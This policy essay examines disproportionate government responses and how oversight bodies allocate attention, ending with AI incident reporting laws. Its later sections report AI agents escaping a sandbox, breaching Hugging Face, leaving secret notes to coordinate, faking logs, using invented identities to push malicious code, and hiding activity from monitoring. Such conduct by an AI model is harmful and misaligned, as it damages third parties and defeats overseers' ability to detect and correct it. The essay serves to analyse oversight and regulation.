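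A precaution that proves unnecessary is not an over-response if the risk justified it when officials took it. Installing sprinklers is reasonable, for example, even though most buildings that have them never burn. Precautions still need a limit, though people disagree about this. *Pandemics and the precautionary principle*, which starts from the report of Sweden's Corona Commission, notes that only some versions of the precautionary principle require measures to be proportionate, and that some people would rather do too much than too little. Sunstein (2005), in *Precautions against What?*, argues that precautions create hazards of their own, so nobody can be cautious about everything at once. Withdrawing the scan reader would expose patients to the errors that overworked radiologists make without it, and the decision should take those errors into account.

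Maor (2019), in *Deliberate disproportionate policy response*, argues that politicians who are vulnerable to voters may deliberately overreact to please them or claim credit, or underreact to avoid blame, which can lead to a deliberate overreaction later. Maor adds that such policies sometimes work. A government that guarantees every deposit in the country to stop a run on one bank promises far more than the losses so far warrant, but the guarantee may cost almost nothing if depositors believe it.

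Reassurance and deterrence are real benefits, and counting them may show that an action that looks excessive is proportionate. But anyone can claim these benefits afterwards. The claim is more believable if officials wrote down the aim beforehand and something measurable, such as the rate of withdrawals, then changed. A minister's improved chance of re-election does not count as a public benefit.

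### What officials could have known

A response has to be judged by the evidence available at the time, because its outcome depends partly on luck. Someone who drives home drunk and arrives safely has still made a bad decision, and an office that learned from such outcomes would repeat bad decisions that happened to turn out well. People who know how events turned out also tend to overestimate how easily anyone could have foreseen the outcome.

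"Available" has to include what officials could have found out with reasonable effort. Otherwise, an office could escape every charge of under-response by reading nothing. When ash from an Icelandic volcano drifted over Europe in April 2010, aviation authorities closed most of the northern airspace because the guidance was to avoid ash at any concentration. Within days they replaced this rule with zones graded by concentration, and flights resumed. The closure was defensible on the first morning, but if experts could agree on tolerable levels in under a week, they could probably have done so before the eruption, and the more damaging mistake may have been not asking them earlier. For an AI office, the effort of finding a warning in an unread report includes the time needed to read every other report that looked equally unpromising.

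Reviews after a crisis often look for only one kind of error. Bavli and colleagues examined a commission on Covid-19 by The Lancet, a medical journal, and 25 articles in its rival The BMJ about the responses of Britain, Canada and the United States. Mentions of harm done by public health measures made up less than 1 per cent of the words in the BMJ articles, and none of the articles weighed harms against benefits. The reviewers had looked almost entirely for underreaction. The word count is good evidence of that, but judging whether lockdowns went too far would require estimates of both their harms and their benefits. Bavli and colleagues also stress harms that are known now. Planners for the next pandemic should use that knowledge, but a verdict on the ministers of March 2020 can include only the harms they had reason to expect, such as lost schooling.

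### Whether a neutral benchmark exists

*Saudi Arabia's costly war in Yemen*, a study of excessive military responses, requires anyone who calls a response excessive to show a gap between it and an ideal baseline. Maor accepts that an overreaction is both an objective fact and a matter of interpretation. Whoever sets the baseline could put it in a different place depending on whether they use a cost-benefit analysis, an expert standard or a survey of the people affected.

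*Fear of Democracy* (Kahan, Slovic and colleagues, 2006) makes a deeper objection to Sunstein's reliance on experts. It argues that regulating a risk also endorses one contested view of how people should live, so expert cost-benefit analysis is not culturally neutral, even if it hides the cultural conflict. The staff made such choices in the scan-reader table. They had to decide how heavily to count a missed tumour and whether patients are wronged when a machine reads their scans without their agreement, and no measurement can settle either question.

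The objection is correct about the weights, but many verdicts stay the same across a wide range of them. Suppose a critic values every prevented harm at some multiple of the staff's figure. Withdrawing the system is best only if that multiple exceeds 6, and a warning is best only if it falls below 0.45. Anyone between those values should prefer to switch off the function for a week. "Clearly" out of proportion, in the two definitions, can reasonably mean that people with quite different values would all reject the response. If the verdict changes within the range of values people actually hold, the dispute is political, and calling one side's choice an overreaction adds nothing.

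### Focusing events and the attention cycle

A workshop description by IPPA, an international association for public policy research, sorts explanations of overreaction into psychological, institutional and strategic ones. Indicator lock and friction belong to the first two groups. They explain why pressure to respond builds, but not why it is released on a particular day. The trigger is often a focusing event, a sudden and visible event that draws the attention of the public and officials to a problem at the same time. This matters because an official who has put off an issue for a year now has both a reason to address it and a public that is watching.

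A focusing event may carry little new information. If an office already has 200 written reports of a fault, a video of the 201st case hardly changes the estimate of how often the fault occurs. The estimate changes a great deal, however, when a video shows for the first time a failure that engineers had called impossible.

In a 1972 article on environmental policy, the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in which public interest in a problem tends to pass through five stages. At first the problem exists but the public ignores it. The public then discovers it with alarm and is enthusiastic about solving it, gradually realizes what real progress would cost, slowly loses interest, and finally gives it only occasional attention. The problem may be equally serious throughout, in which case an office that followed public interest would do too much in the second stage and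 too little in the fourth.

Downs relied on observation and offered no statistics. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested the idea on 2,071 foundings, replacements and abolitions of US federal organisations between 1933 and 1982. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. In environmental policy, 67 per cent of the events fell in the 1970s and the first years of the 1980s. The peaks came during or just after the height of public concern.

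Activity then fell, but stayed above its old level. In five policy areas, it averaged 66 per cent more after the peak decade than before. That figure is shaky because one of the five, education, peaked in the last decade of the data, which left no later period to compare. It is still plausible that activity stays higher because enthusiasm leads to new agencies, whose employees and clients keep working on the problem after everyone else has lost interest. A burst of attention can therefore permanently correct a long neglect, or leave behind an agency that the problem never warranted.

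### Availability cascades

Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, explain how one salient event can change the beliefs of a whole country. People often judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, a habit called the availability heuristic. In an availability cascade, people repeat a belief, which makes it come to mind more easily and seem more plausible to others, who then repeat it themselves.

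Two motives keep the process going. In an informational cascade, people who know little rely on what others seem to believe. If two neighbours say the water is unsafe, a third who has only weak evidence that it is safe may sensibly agree. A fourth then hears three opinions based on two pieces of evidence. In a reputational cascade, people go along in public to avoid disapproval, whatever they privately think. Activists, companies or officials who try to start a cascade are called "availability entrepreneurs".

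The article's main case is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built around a dump that held more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste. The canal overflowed in 1976. In early 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found low levels of carcinogens in basements but judged them no threat. Alarming newspaper stories continued, and Lois Gibbs, a resident, organised petitions and protests. That August the state and then President Carter declared emergencies, and the state agreed to relocate 239 families. Studies presented to Congress in early 1979 reported very high rates of miscarriage and disease, and people who questioned them faced fierce criticism. Carter had another 700 families moved in 1980, and Congress passed the Superfund law, which provided $1.6 billion over five years to clean up waste sites. In 1982 the EPA reported that 6,000 samples had shown no evidence of contamination.

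Kuran and Sunstein treat this as a costly error, but judged by the evidence available at the time, the response is only partly defensible or harder to assess. Other scientists took two years to discredit the 1979 studies, so an official who moved families in the meantime had a respectable reason, though the EPA's earlier finding was evidence against doing so. The legislation is harder to assess from this case. Congress had allocated $13.6 billion to cleaning up waste sites by 1994, and whether that was too much depends on the danger at all of those sites.

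Kuran and Sunstein acknowledge that such campaigns often do good by forcing debate on long-neglected problems. They chose their main examples because the outcome was bad, so the examples show that harmful cascades happen, but not how often. Governments may also copy one another. Hafsi and Baba (2022), in *Exploring the Process of Policy Overreaction*, studied three countries' responses to Covid-19 and proposed a sequence in which negative emotions build up, fear spreads, governments imitate each other's decisions, and the crisis becomes intractable. Three cases are too few to test this hypothesis about lockdowns.

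### Media storms and Congress

Walgrave, Boydstun and colleagues (2017), in *The Non-Linear Effect of Information on Political Attention*, tested whether politicians respond more strongly to each piece of news once coverage has surged. The budget studies had no input that anyone could count, whereas this study had news coverage.

The study used 31,034 front-page stories from the New York Times and 15,435 congressional hearings from 1996 to 2006, and calculated the monthly share of stories and of hearings that went to each of 16 domestic topics. A topic was in a media storm if its coverage rose by at least 150 per cent from one week to the next, filled at least a fifth of the front page, and stayed exceptional for a week or more. There were 61 storms. The model related a topic's share of hearings to its average coverage over the previous three months and to the number of those months with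 a storm. It controlled for lasting differences between topics, earlier hearings, public concern, and how much a few stories dominated the news.

On average, a one-percentage-point increase in an issue's share of front-page coverage was associated with a 0.44-point increase in its share of congressional hearings. Without a media storm, the increase was 0.26 points. Each month with a storm added 0.13, bringing the effect to 0.39 after one such month and 0.66 after three. When Walgrave and colleagues analysed the two kinds of observations separately, the effect was 0.68 with a storm and 0.20 without one, but storms were so rare that this difference was only marginally significant.

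The model also subtracts 2.4 points from a topic's share of hearings for each storm month. The steeper slope makes up for this only when coverage averages more than about 18 per cent of the front page over three months. At 30 per cent, coverage with one storm month adds 9.4 points to the predicted share of hearings, compared with 7.8 without a storm. At 10 per cent, it adds 1.5 points, compared with 2.6. So for all but the largest stories, the model predicts fewer hearings after a storm than after the same amount of steady coverage. The model explains only about 5 per cent of the variation within topics over time.

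The study supports the view that Congress responds non-linearly to news, at least for very big stories. It does not establish that Congress overreacted to the problems themselves, because Walgrave and colleagues deliberately did not assess whether the coverage was proportionate. The media storms they studied include the attacks of 11 September 2001, which deserved many hearings, and the dispute over the feeding tube of one patient, Terri Schiavo. Distinguishing such cases requires a measure of importance that doesn't come from newspapers. Hearings also generate news, though the effect of coverage on hearings appeared stronger.

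### Three invented cases

A response should be judged against the risk known at the time, even if no harm followed. Suppose a regulator receives fifty short reports of odd answers from a pensions chatbot and reads none of them, and an audit a year later finds that all fifty were harmless. Checking each one properly would have taken half a day, or 25 analyst-days in total, at a cost of about £12,500 in salaries. If records at the time showed that one such report in 200 preceded a failure costing £10 million, and that a prompt check prevented half of these failures, checking all fifty would have saved an expected £1.25 million. Ignoring them was then an under-response, even though there was a 78 per cent chance that none would precede a failure. If the rate had been one in 200,000, the expected saving would have been £1,250, and ignoring the reports would have been sensible.

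The audit does not show which of these verdicts is right. A reviewer could decide by looking at the follow-up record of similar reports and a log of how the analysts spent the 25 days, since a more dangerous case may have needed that time. If no follow-up record existed, the regulator could have checked five of the reports in two and a half days, and not doing so would count against it.

Suppose a household robot throws a pan across a kitchen on live television. It hits nobody, but millions watch the clip, and the regulator halts the use of all 200,000 robots for three months. The lack of injuries is weak evidence about the danger. If the fault logs show that studio lights had blinded a sensor, a warning would have been enough. If the cause was an update installed on every robot, only luck prevented injuries, and it was reasonable to halt use until the manufacturer repaired the software.

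An investigator also needs the date on which engineers found the cause, because the first two days of the halt, spent investigating, may be proportionate even if the remaining three months are not. To find out whether the film drove the decision, the investigator could check how the regulator handled earlier written reports of equally dangerous faults. If it merely filed them, it was responding to the film. If minutes from before the halt show that the aim was to reassure owners, surveys of their confidence are relevant, and so is whether a shorter halt would have reassured them equally well.

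The third regulator acts on a forecast. Experts estimate a 10 per cent chance that criminals will use AI agents to shut down a regional payment system within two years, and a shutdown would cost £2 billion. The regulator spends £40 million on measures that should halve the chance, and no attack comes. The expected benefit was £100 million, so on those figures the spending was proportionate. If the evidence had supported a chance of only 1 per cent, the expected benefit would have been £10 million and the same measures would have been an over-response.

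Two years without an attack are weak evidence about which estimate was right. With the measures in place, the chance of no attack was 95 per cent on the experts' figure and 99.5 per cent on the lower one, so this outcome is only about 5 per cent more likely under the lower figure. Investigators would learn more from the reasoning behind the forecast and from the experts' record on many other forecasts. If their estimates are reliable, about one in ten of the events they rated at 10 per cent should have happened. Investigators could also look for attempted attacks that the measures stopped, and compare similar payment systems whose regulators did nothing. If the experts had lowered their estimate to 1 per cent after six months and the regulator had kept spending, the verdict on its response would have to change from that date.

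## How agencies divide attention internally

Each of the invented regulators had one decision to make. A real agency has many at once, more than any director can study, so directors delegate to specialized units. For example, one unit handles floods and another handles fires, each with its own specialists, files and routines. This lets the agency work on several problems in parallel instead of one at a time.

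*Political Limits to the Processing of Policy Problems* (May, Jochim and Pump, 2013) describes a drawback of delegation in American government. Dividing problems among institutions lets them handle many problems efficiently, but complex problems suffer because each institution sees only one side. The Deepwater Horizon oil spill was as much about ocean health as about the Gulf of Mexico's fishing communities, but policymakers concentrated on what BP owed local economies.

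Links between units help up to a point. Closely connected institutions pass a problem along familiar channels and agree on a response more easily, but they tend to treat a new problem like the last one. Loosely connected institutions each define the problem to fit their own remit. *Widespread Policy Disruption* (May, Sapotichne and Workman, 2009) sets out to explain events that disrupt many areas of policy at once, as the attacks of 11 September 2001 did. After the attacks, congressional committees worked out separately what the terrorist threat meant and what to do about it.

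### Pulling one problem to the top

Leaders are tempted to take charge of an urgent problem themselves when it is spread across many offices. *Organizing Attention* (May, Workman and Jones, 2008) examines what happens when they do. Politicians constantly make demands of agencies, from routine orders to cut red tape to exceptional ones to change priorities. The paper's theory is that an agency's response depends on how it has organised its attention. It illustrates this by tracing federal agencies' attention to terrorism as the threat gained prominence in the 1980s and 1990s and became a leading issue after 2001. President Bush first set up an Office of Homeland Security to focus the agencies on terrorism. The Department of Homeland Security followed in November 2002, in what *The Paradox of Agency Issue Attention* (May and Workman, 2009) calls the largest federal reorganisation since 1946.

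Leaders have no more time than anyone else and can control only what they have time to consider, so concentrating authority at the top gives them less control over the content and speed of policy than it appears to.

An agency might have eight unit heads who each settle five decisions a week, or forty in all, and a director who can settle ten. An order that sends every terrorism decision to the director works well while there are eight a week. If an attack raises that to twenty, ten are left over every week. After ten weeks a hundred are waiting, which would take the director another ten weeks to clear even if no new ones arrived. During that time the director has looked at nothing else, while the unit heads, who have lost half their decisions, have time to spare. The director could settle a few general rules and delegate the individual cases to the units again.

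Charles Perrow, a sociologist of organisations, criticised the new department on similar grounds. *The Disaster after 9/11* argues that Congress fell back on centralised control because legislators turn to that design most readily, although giving diverse, decentralised units more power would have suited the problem better.

One case, involving a single department and a single threat, cannot show how often centralisation fails. It is also unclear whether scattered attention had worked better, since attention was scattered when the attacks happened. However, the limit on a director's time would apply to any agency.

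### FEMA, pulled in both directions

Leaders' attention to one problem can also weaken an agency's work on others. The leaders of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), for example, have moved it towards national security and away again. President Carter founded it in 1979, mainly to deal with natural disasters and secondarily to prepare for nuclear attack. *Using Organizations* (Perrow, 2005) recounts that the Reagan administration reversed these priorities. FEMA paid for an advanced communications network, but it was secret and the disaster staff could not use it. When Hurricane Andrew approached in 1992, the staff bought walkie-talkies from the electronics chain Radio Shack.

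James Lee Witt, who became FEMA's director in 1993, rebuilt the agency around natural hazards. After 2001, in Perrow's account, counter-terrorism again consumed its capacity for disasters. FEMA became part of the Department of Homeland Security in 2003 and lost control of the federal grants that help states and localities prepare for emergencies. By 2005, three of every four of those grants went to counter-terrorism. FEMA's total funding had risen somewhat, but its money for disasters had shrunk. In a union survey of 84 employees, 80 per cent said FEMA had become a poorer agency. When Hurricane Katrina later flooded New Orleans, evacuation flights waited while officials looked for more than fifty air marshals to ride on them, because FEMA said security rules adopted after 2001 required it.

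A year before Katrina, Roberts (2004) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Reputation and Federal Emergency Preparedness Agencies, 1948-2003*, after interviewing 23 current or former senior FEMA employees and others in the field and comparing favourable with unfavourable newspaper editorials. After the September 11 attacks, the FBI moved 518 agents from drug crime to counter-terrorism, where only 153 had worked before. FEMA's political leaders also planned to overhaul the agency around counter-terrorism, but they reversed course, and its organisation and procedures stayed much the same. Roberts credits FEMA's reputation among politicians and the public for handling natural disasters well, which gave its managers leverage to define its mission.

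The two accounts conflict less than they appear to, because Roberts examined FEMA's mission and structure, while Perrow examined its money, people and performance. A good reputation may protect an agency's formal structure even as it loses funding and experienced staff, and Roberts had already noted that FEMA was losing funds and authority. Katrina is evidence that FEMA's reputation protected it less than it seemed to in 2004.

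The evidence that counter-terrorism caused FEMA's failure after Katrina is weaker. The administration announced the end of Project Impact, FEMA's main programme for reducing future damage, on the day of the Nisqually earthquake in February 2001, more than six months before the September 11 attacks. Perrow also blames privatisation and political appointments, and considers the possibility that Katrina would have overwhelmed even a healthy agency. His best reply to that possibility is that many of the failures had little to do with overload, because staff followed inappropriate rules and feared acting without permission. FEMA seemed to cope with four Florida hurricanes in 2004, which may mean that it still had the capacity, or that those storms were easier to handle and Florida mattered more to the White House. The grants are good evidence that terrorism displaced other work, but how much this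 contributed to the failure in New Orleans is unknown. Perrow, writing within weeks of the storm, said that the question needed more research.

Roberts also shows displacement in the other direction. Witt's slogan was "all hazards", but a longtime employee told Roberts that Witt had "reduced the importance of some hazards at the expense of others". In the 1990s FEMA declined to train emergency workers for attacks with weapons of mass destruction. A former civil defence official recalled asking Witt twice and being refused. Witt said the attorney general had refused to transfer the relevant office to FEMA. He often pointed out that only two of more than 500 emergencies and major disasters in that decade involved terrorism. That count was a fair guide to FEMA's weekly workload, but it gave a minor flood the same weight as a catastrophe. An AI body could use the same reasoning to justify spending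 all its time on incidents, even though its mandate also mentioned long-term risks.

### What units send upwards

Units also influence what their superiors notice. Workman (2015), using a database of federal regulation since the 1980s, describes how agencies and Congress influence each other. Agencies help to shape Congress's agenda by monitoring problems, defining them and supplying information. Congress influences agencies by moving issues between them, bundling issues together and encouraging agencies to compete. Competition gives Congress more than one description of a problem, but it also gives each agency a reason to make its own problem sound urgent. The director of an AI body who receives reports from an incident unit and a testing unit is in a similar position, and should expect both reports to be partly bids for staff.

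The size of an organisation may affect how smoothly it changes. In *Organisation, information processing, and policy change in US federal bureaucracies*, Workman, Robinson and Bark (2024) collected 63,289 items from the federal regulatory agenda between 2008 and 2016 and modelled the changes that exceeded a high threshold. Larger organisations changed more smoothly than smaller ones, whose distributions had fatter tails, meaning that extreme changes were more common. They conclude that large bureaucracies may adapt more easily than small, nimble organisations, contrary to the usual belief.

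If this holds for AI bodies, with their forty or a hundred specialists, they should be prone to sudden shifts in attention. But some of the difference may be arithmetic. When one of a department's fifty units switches entirely to a new problem, the department's total output hardly changes, whereas the same decision in an agency of two units changes half its work. A department could therefore look stable even if one of its units has neglected something for years. Size is also hard to separate from legal form, since the comparison was between departments, independent boards and commissions, and government corporations.

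Governments can also move small bodies easily. By August 2026 the new British prime minister, Andy Burnham, had disbanded the department that housed the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government. Kahn (2026), in *A troubling rogue AI incident ...*, expects the move to help make the institute's new director more influential than earlier ones. It may well do so, but the institute's warnings will now compete for the time of people who also coordinate the rest of the government.

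### Police patrols and fire alarms

Leaders who delegate still need a way to find out what their units, or the companies they regulate, have done. The political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two methods in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984). In police-patrol oversight, Congress examines a sample of an agency's activities on its own initiative to find and deter violations. In fire-alarm oversight, Congress sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups inspect an agency's decisions, complain about them and seek a remedy. Congress then responds to the complaints.

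When scholars criticised Congress for neglecting oversight, McCubbins and Schwartz replied that it had sensibly chosen alarms over patrols. On patrol, legislators spend most of their time examining activities that turn out to be fine, and they still miss any violation outside their sample. With alarms, other people do much of the searching, and legislators can claim credit for dealing with matters that voters care about.

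Critics have questioned both the description and the recommendation. Joel Aberbach, in *Keeping a Watchful Eye* (1990), found that congressional committees had greatly increased their active oversight since the 1960s, so patrols were more common than the theory implied. Arthur Lupia and McCubbins returned to the subject in 1994 and concluded that whether a legislator can learn from an alarm depends on whether the person raising it has reasons to tell the truth, such as shared interests or a penalty for lying. Alarms also favour groups organised enough to complain, and they can't alert legislators to dangers nobody has noticed. May, Jochim and Pump list terrorism, ocean health and critical infrastructure among the problems with few organised advocates.

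For AI, pre-release tests are patrols, and portals for incident reports and whistleblowers are alarms. Alarms can catch problems that patrols miss. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* notes that outside researchers discovered unpredictable behaviour by AI agents before the companies' own monitoring did. But alarms can fail if AI agents conceal their actions. In July's breach of Hugging Face, hundreds of OpenAI's agents took steps to hide their activity from the company's staff, according to an article by two legal researchers that Common Dreams summarised.

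The two methods work best together when patrols go where alarms are unlikely. Imagine 1,000 AI systems, 20 of which have a dangerous fault. Ten of the faults are in products whose users can see something is wrong, and complaints reveal eight of them. The other ten are among 100 systems that companies use internally, where no outsider would notice. A regulator that inspects 50 systems a year at random will find one fault on average, quite possibly one that users have already reported. If it inspects 50 of the internal systems instead, it will find five on average. These figures assume that an inspection always finds the fault, which is optimistic but favours both ways of choosing equally. The regulator needs legal access to the internal systems, however, and an institute that tests only what companies volunteer cannot target its inspections this way.

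### One unit or two

An AI oversight body that both tests models and responds to incidents has to decide whether the same people should do both jobs. For example, a body with twenty analysts might have 100 analyst-days a week. Testing takes 60 and incidents normally take 30, which leaves 10 spare. Incidents might then need 100 analyst-days a week for four weeks.

| Arrangement during the four weeks | Incident work left undone (analyst-days) | Testing left undone (analyst-days) |
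|---|---|---|
| Separate units, 8 analysts on incidents and 12 on testing | 240 | 0 |
| Joint unit that puts incidents first | 0 | 240 |
| Separate units, with 4 testers lent to incidents | 160 | 80 |

Merging the units does not add analyst time and only changes which work waits. In every row, 240 analyst-days of work have to wait, and at 10 spare analyst-days a week the body needs 24 weeks to catch up. With separate units, testers continue their usual work even when an agent still has access to somebody's network and all of them should be helping with the incident. A joint unit may stop testing a model that is two weeks from release to investigate an agent that its operator has already shut down.

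A joint unit can share information more easily. Testers can use incidents to decide what to test for, and they can tell incident investigators whether a behaviour is new. With separate units, one might hold a report of an agent creating fake accounts and the other a test result showing the same behaviour, with nobody seeing both. But a joint unit may also ask the analyst who found no danger in a model to investigate the accident that the test failed to predict.

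The lending arrangement seems the best of the three for most bodies, provided that the units share their case files and agree in advance how many people can move and for how long. A limit set during an emergency is likely to be exceeded. This judgement rests on reasoning, because AI bodies have little experience of either design. A staff of six would have to share the work anyway. Work on long-horizon risks needs its own protection, because no angry victims or waiting companies are pressing for it.

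### Who investigates the investigator

One event in AISI's own testing fell within the remit of both kinds of unit. On 28 July 2026, its security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, explains that staff had set seven models a hacking challenge on simulated networks, in 122 runs. They had given the models access to the open internet and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the most they could do.

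In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35. These rates are a weak basis for comparing the models because the runs were not independent. One agent left messages and accounts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and later agents found and used them. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press its maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said that harm had sometimes been only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance.

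Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July, so agents had been acting against outsiders for up to three days. Nobody had set up monitoring of the runs as they happened, and a general security check caught the traffic. The maintainer had also noticed something wrong, but fake identities would give an outsider little idea which institution to warn. The kind of alarm McCubbins and Schwartz describe depends on outsiders knowing whom to alert.

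AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier, weaker models, and admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". An old decision escapes attention because it produces no reports or complaints, so it stays in force until an accident or a scheduled review prompts staff to reconsider it. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access each time, which makes them reconsider the risk without waiting for either.

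The response also took time from other work. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and assigned several teams to security, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. By 1 October it could resume most of its testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The pause was easy to justify, but it meant that one of the few public bodies equipped to run the riskiest tests did not run them for about two months.

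AISI discovered the incident, contained it, investigated it and wrote the public account. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) quotes Rishi Sunak, the former prime minister who created the institute, as saying that AI companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". The same reasoning applies to a public laboratory. AISI had good reasons to investigate first, because its staff had the logs and knew the test, and an outsider could not have shut down the runs within an hour. Its report is also franker than many companies' disclosures in its admissions about monitoring and badly configured tasks. But the report describes the episode as exactly the sort of behaviour that AISI exists to uncover, although the exercise was meant to measure hacking skill and staff learned about the deception from a network alert. An outside investigator would probably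 have given that more emphasis.

The institute said in August that it intended to have METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, carry out an independent review. The two were still discussing its scope. METR has the expertise, but it runs similar tests. METR (2026) reported at the end of August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. AISI calls the settings it used common practice in the field, and a reviewer from the same field may be slow to ask whether that practice was reckless. The field is also small. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that safety non-profits around the world use AISI's evaluation tools, and *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (AISI, 2026) describes the institute's current work with developers on shared practices for managing such risks.

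The METR review appears not to have come out by early December, but AISI published its own analysis of Mythos 5's behaviour on 23 October. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they were aware of being tested. Both organisations have a stake in the answer, since better training would be good news for Anthropic and test awareness would cast doubt on tests like AISI's. AISI also depends on Anthropic's goodwill for access to its models.

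Other candidates also have drawbacks. The National Cyber Security Centre helped repair the test environment, so it would be reviewing work it had supported. A parliamentary committee is independent of the institute but has few people who can read an agent's logs. A workable compromise would be an investigator from outside AI testing, with technical staff on loan from a group such as METR and the power to set the scope and publish the findings. An investigator limited to the logs could explain what the agents did but not why managers had left the internet open.

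Such a review need not take much of analysts' time. At half a day for each of the 122 runs, reading them all would take 61 analyst-days, or about a month for three people. AISI has also promised to check its past evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody noticed, which is a much larger job. The outside team could leave most of that job to AISI and reread a random sample, including runs that AISI's staff had already judged harmless.

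## Reporting thresholds and the events they let through

An outside team could reread AISI's 122 runs because the institute kept the logs and told the public what had happened. If a company's agents do something similar, an oversight body may never hear of it unless the law requires the company to report it. A reporting threshold is the legal test for whether a developer must report an event. It allocates attention before any analyst sees a case, because analysts spend no time on events below it and can't return to them later, as they could to a postponed file. Developers apply the test first, so the oversight body mostly sees events that the companies' own lawyers decided were reportable.

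### What companies must report, and when

California's law, SB 53, covers developers of "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, counts four kinds of event as a "critical safety incident":

- Somebody steals, changes or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and death or bodily injury results.
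- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such deception.

A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

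These tests can require a report on a minor event but not on a much more harmful one. If a model escapes its developer's control and a technician burns a hand as a result, the developer must file a report. But the developer does not have to report a model that attacks a chain of hospitals on its own and causes $900 million of damage, as long as the model injures nobody and does not deceive the developer.

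The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same four-part definition. The EU AI Act instead defines a "serious incident" as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report serious incidents to national authorities. Under Article 55, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report them to the AI Office "without undue delay". The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for these models specifies the deadlines in days.

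| Regime | Events that require a report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Injury or death from compromised weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; deception of the developer that shows a higher catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same as California | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has facts that support a reasonable belief, that an incident occurred; 24 hours for imminent danger | Begins 1 January 2027 |
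| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Same as California | 72 hours after the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief; 24 hours for imminent danger | Begins 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems | 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement; 10 days for a death; 15 days for the rest | Originally due on 2 August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone the high-risk rules it depends on |
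| EU Code of Practice | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 days for a death; 15 days for other serious harm | Voluntary; the duty behind it, in Article 55, has applied since 2 August 2025 |

Only the Californian and European duties apply to developers of frontier models this month. Most of the Illinois law takes effect on 1 January, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, and its rules on safety frameworks and independent audits follow a year later.

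All five regimes tie deadlines to severity. The American states shorten the deadline to 24 hours only when somebody may soon die or suffer serious injury, and that warning may go to the police instead of the office that handles AI reports. The European deadlines vary with the kind of harm. Of the five, only the Code has a separate deadline for cybersecurity breaches, the kind of incident that AI agents caused most visibly in 2026.

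The event that starts a reporting deadline can matter more than the deadline's length. Suppose a company finds alarming logs on day 1 but does not finish its investigation until day 40. In Illinois, if the logs are enough for a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, the report is due on day 4. In California, the company could argue that it "discovered" the incident only on day 40, which would make the report due on day 55.

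The three state laws also rank reports after they arrive. Officials "shall" review reports from developers and "may" review reports from members of the public. The distinction is understandable, because a public portal attracts mistaken and frivolous reports. But a busy office will postpone the public's reports first, although outsiders are most likely to notice what a company has missed.

### The Hugging Face breach

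In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with the filters that normally stop them switched off. The models worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only outside link was an internal service that fetched software packages. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models found an unknown flaw in that service and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke in, partly with stolen credentials. The attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions. Hugging Face detected and stopped it days before OpenAI connected it to the test.

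The news site Mission Local adds that about 1,200 agents found a message board where they could leave each other secret notes, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Agents also faked parts of their activity logs.

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The breach killed or injured no one, and no public account puts the damage near $1 billion, so it could qualify only as deception of the developer.

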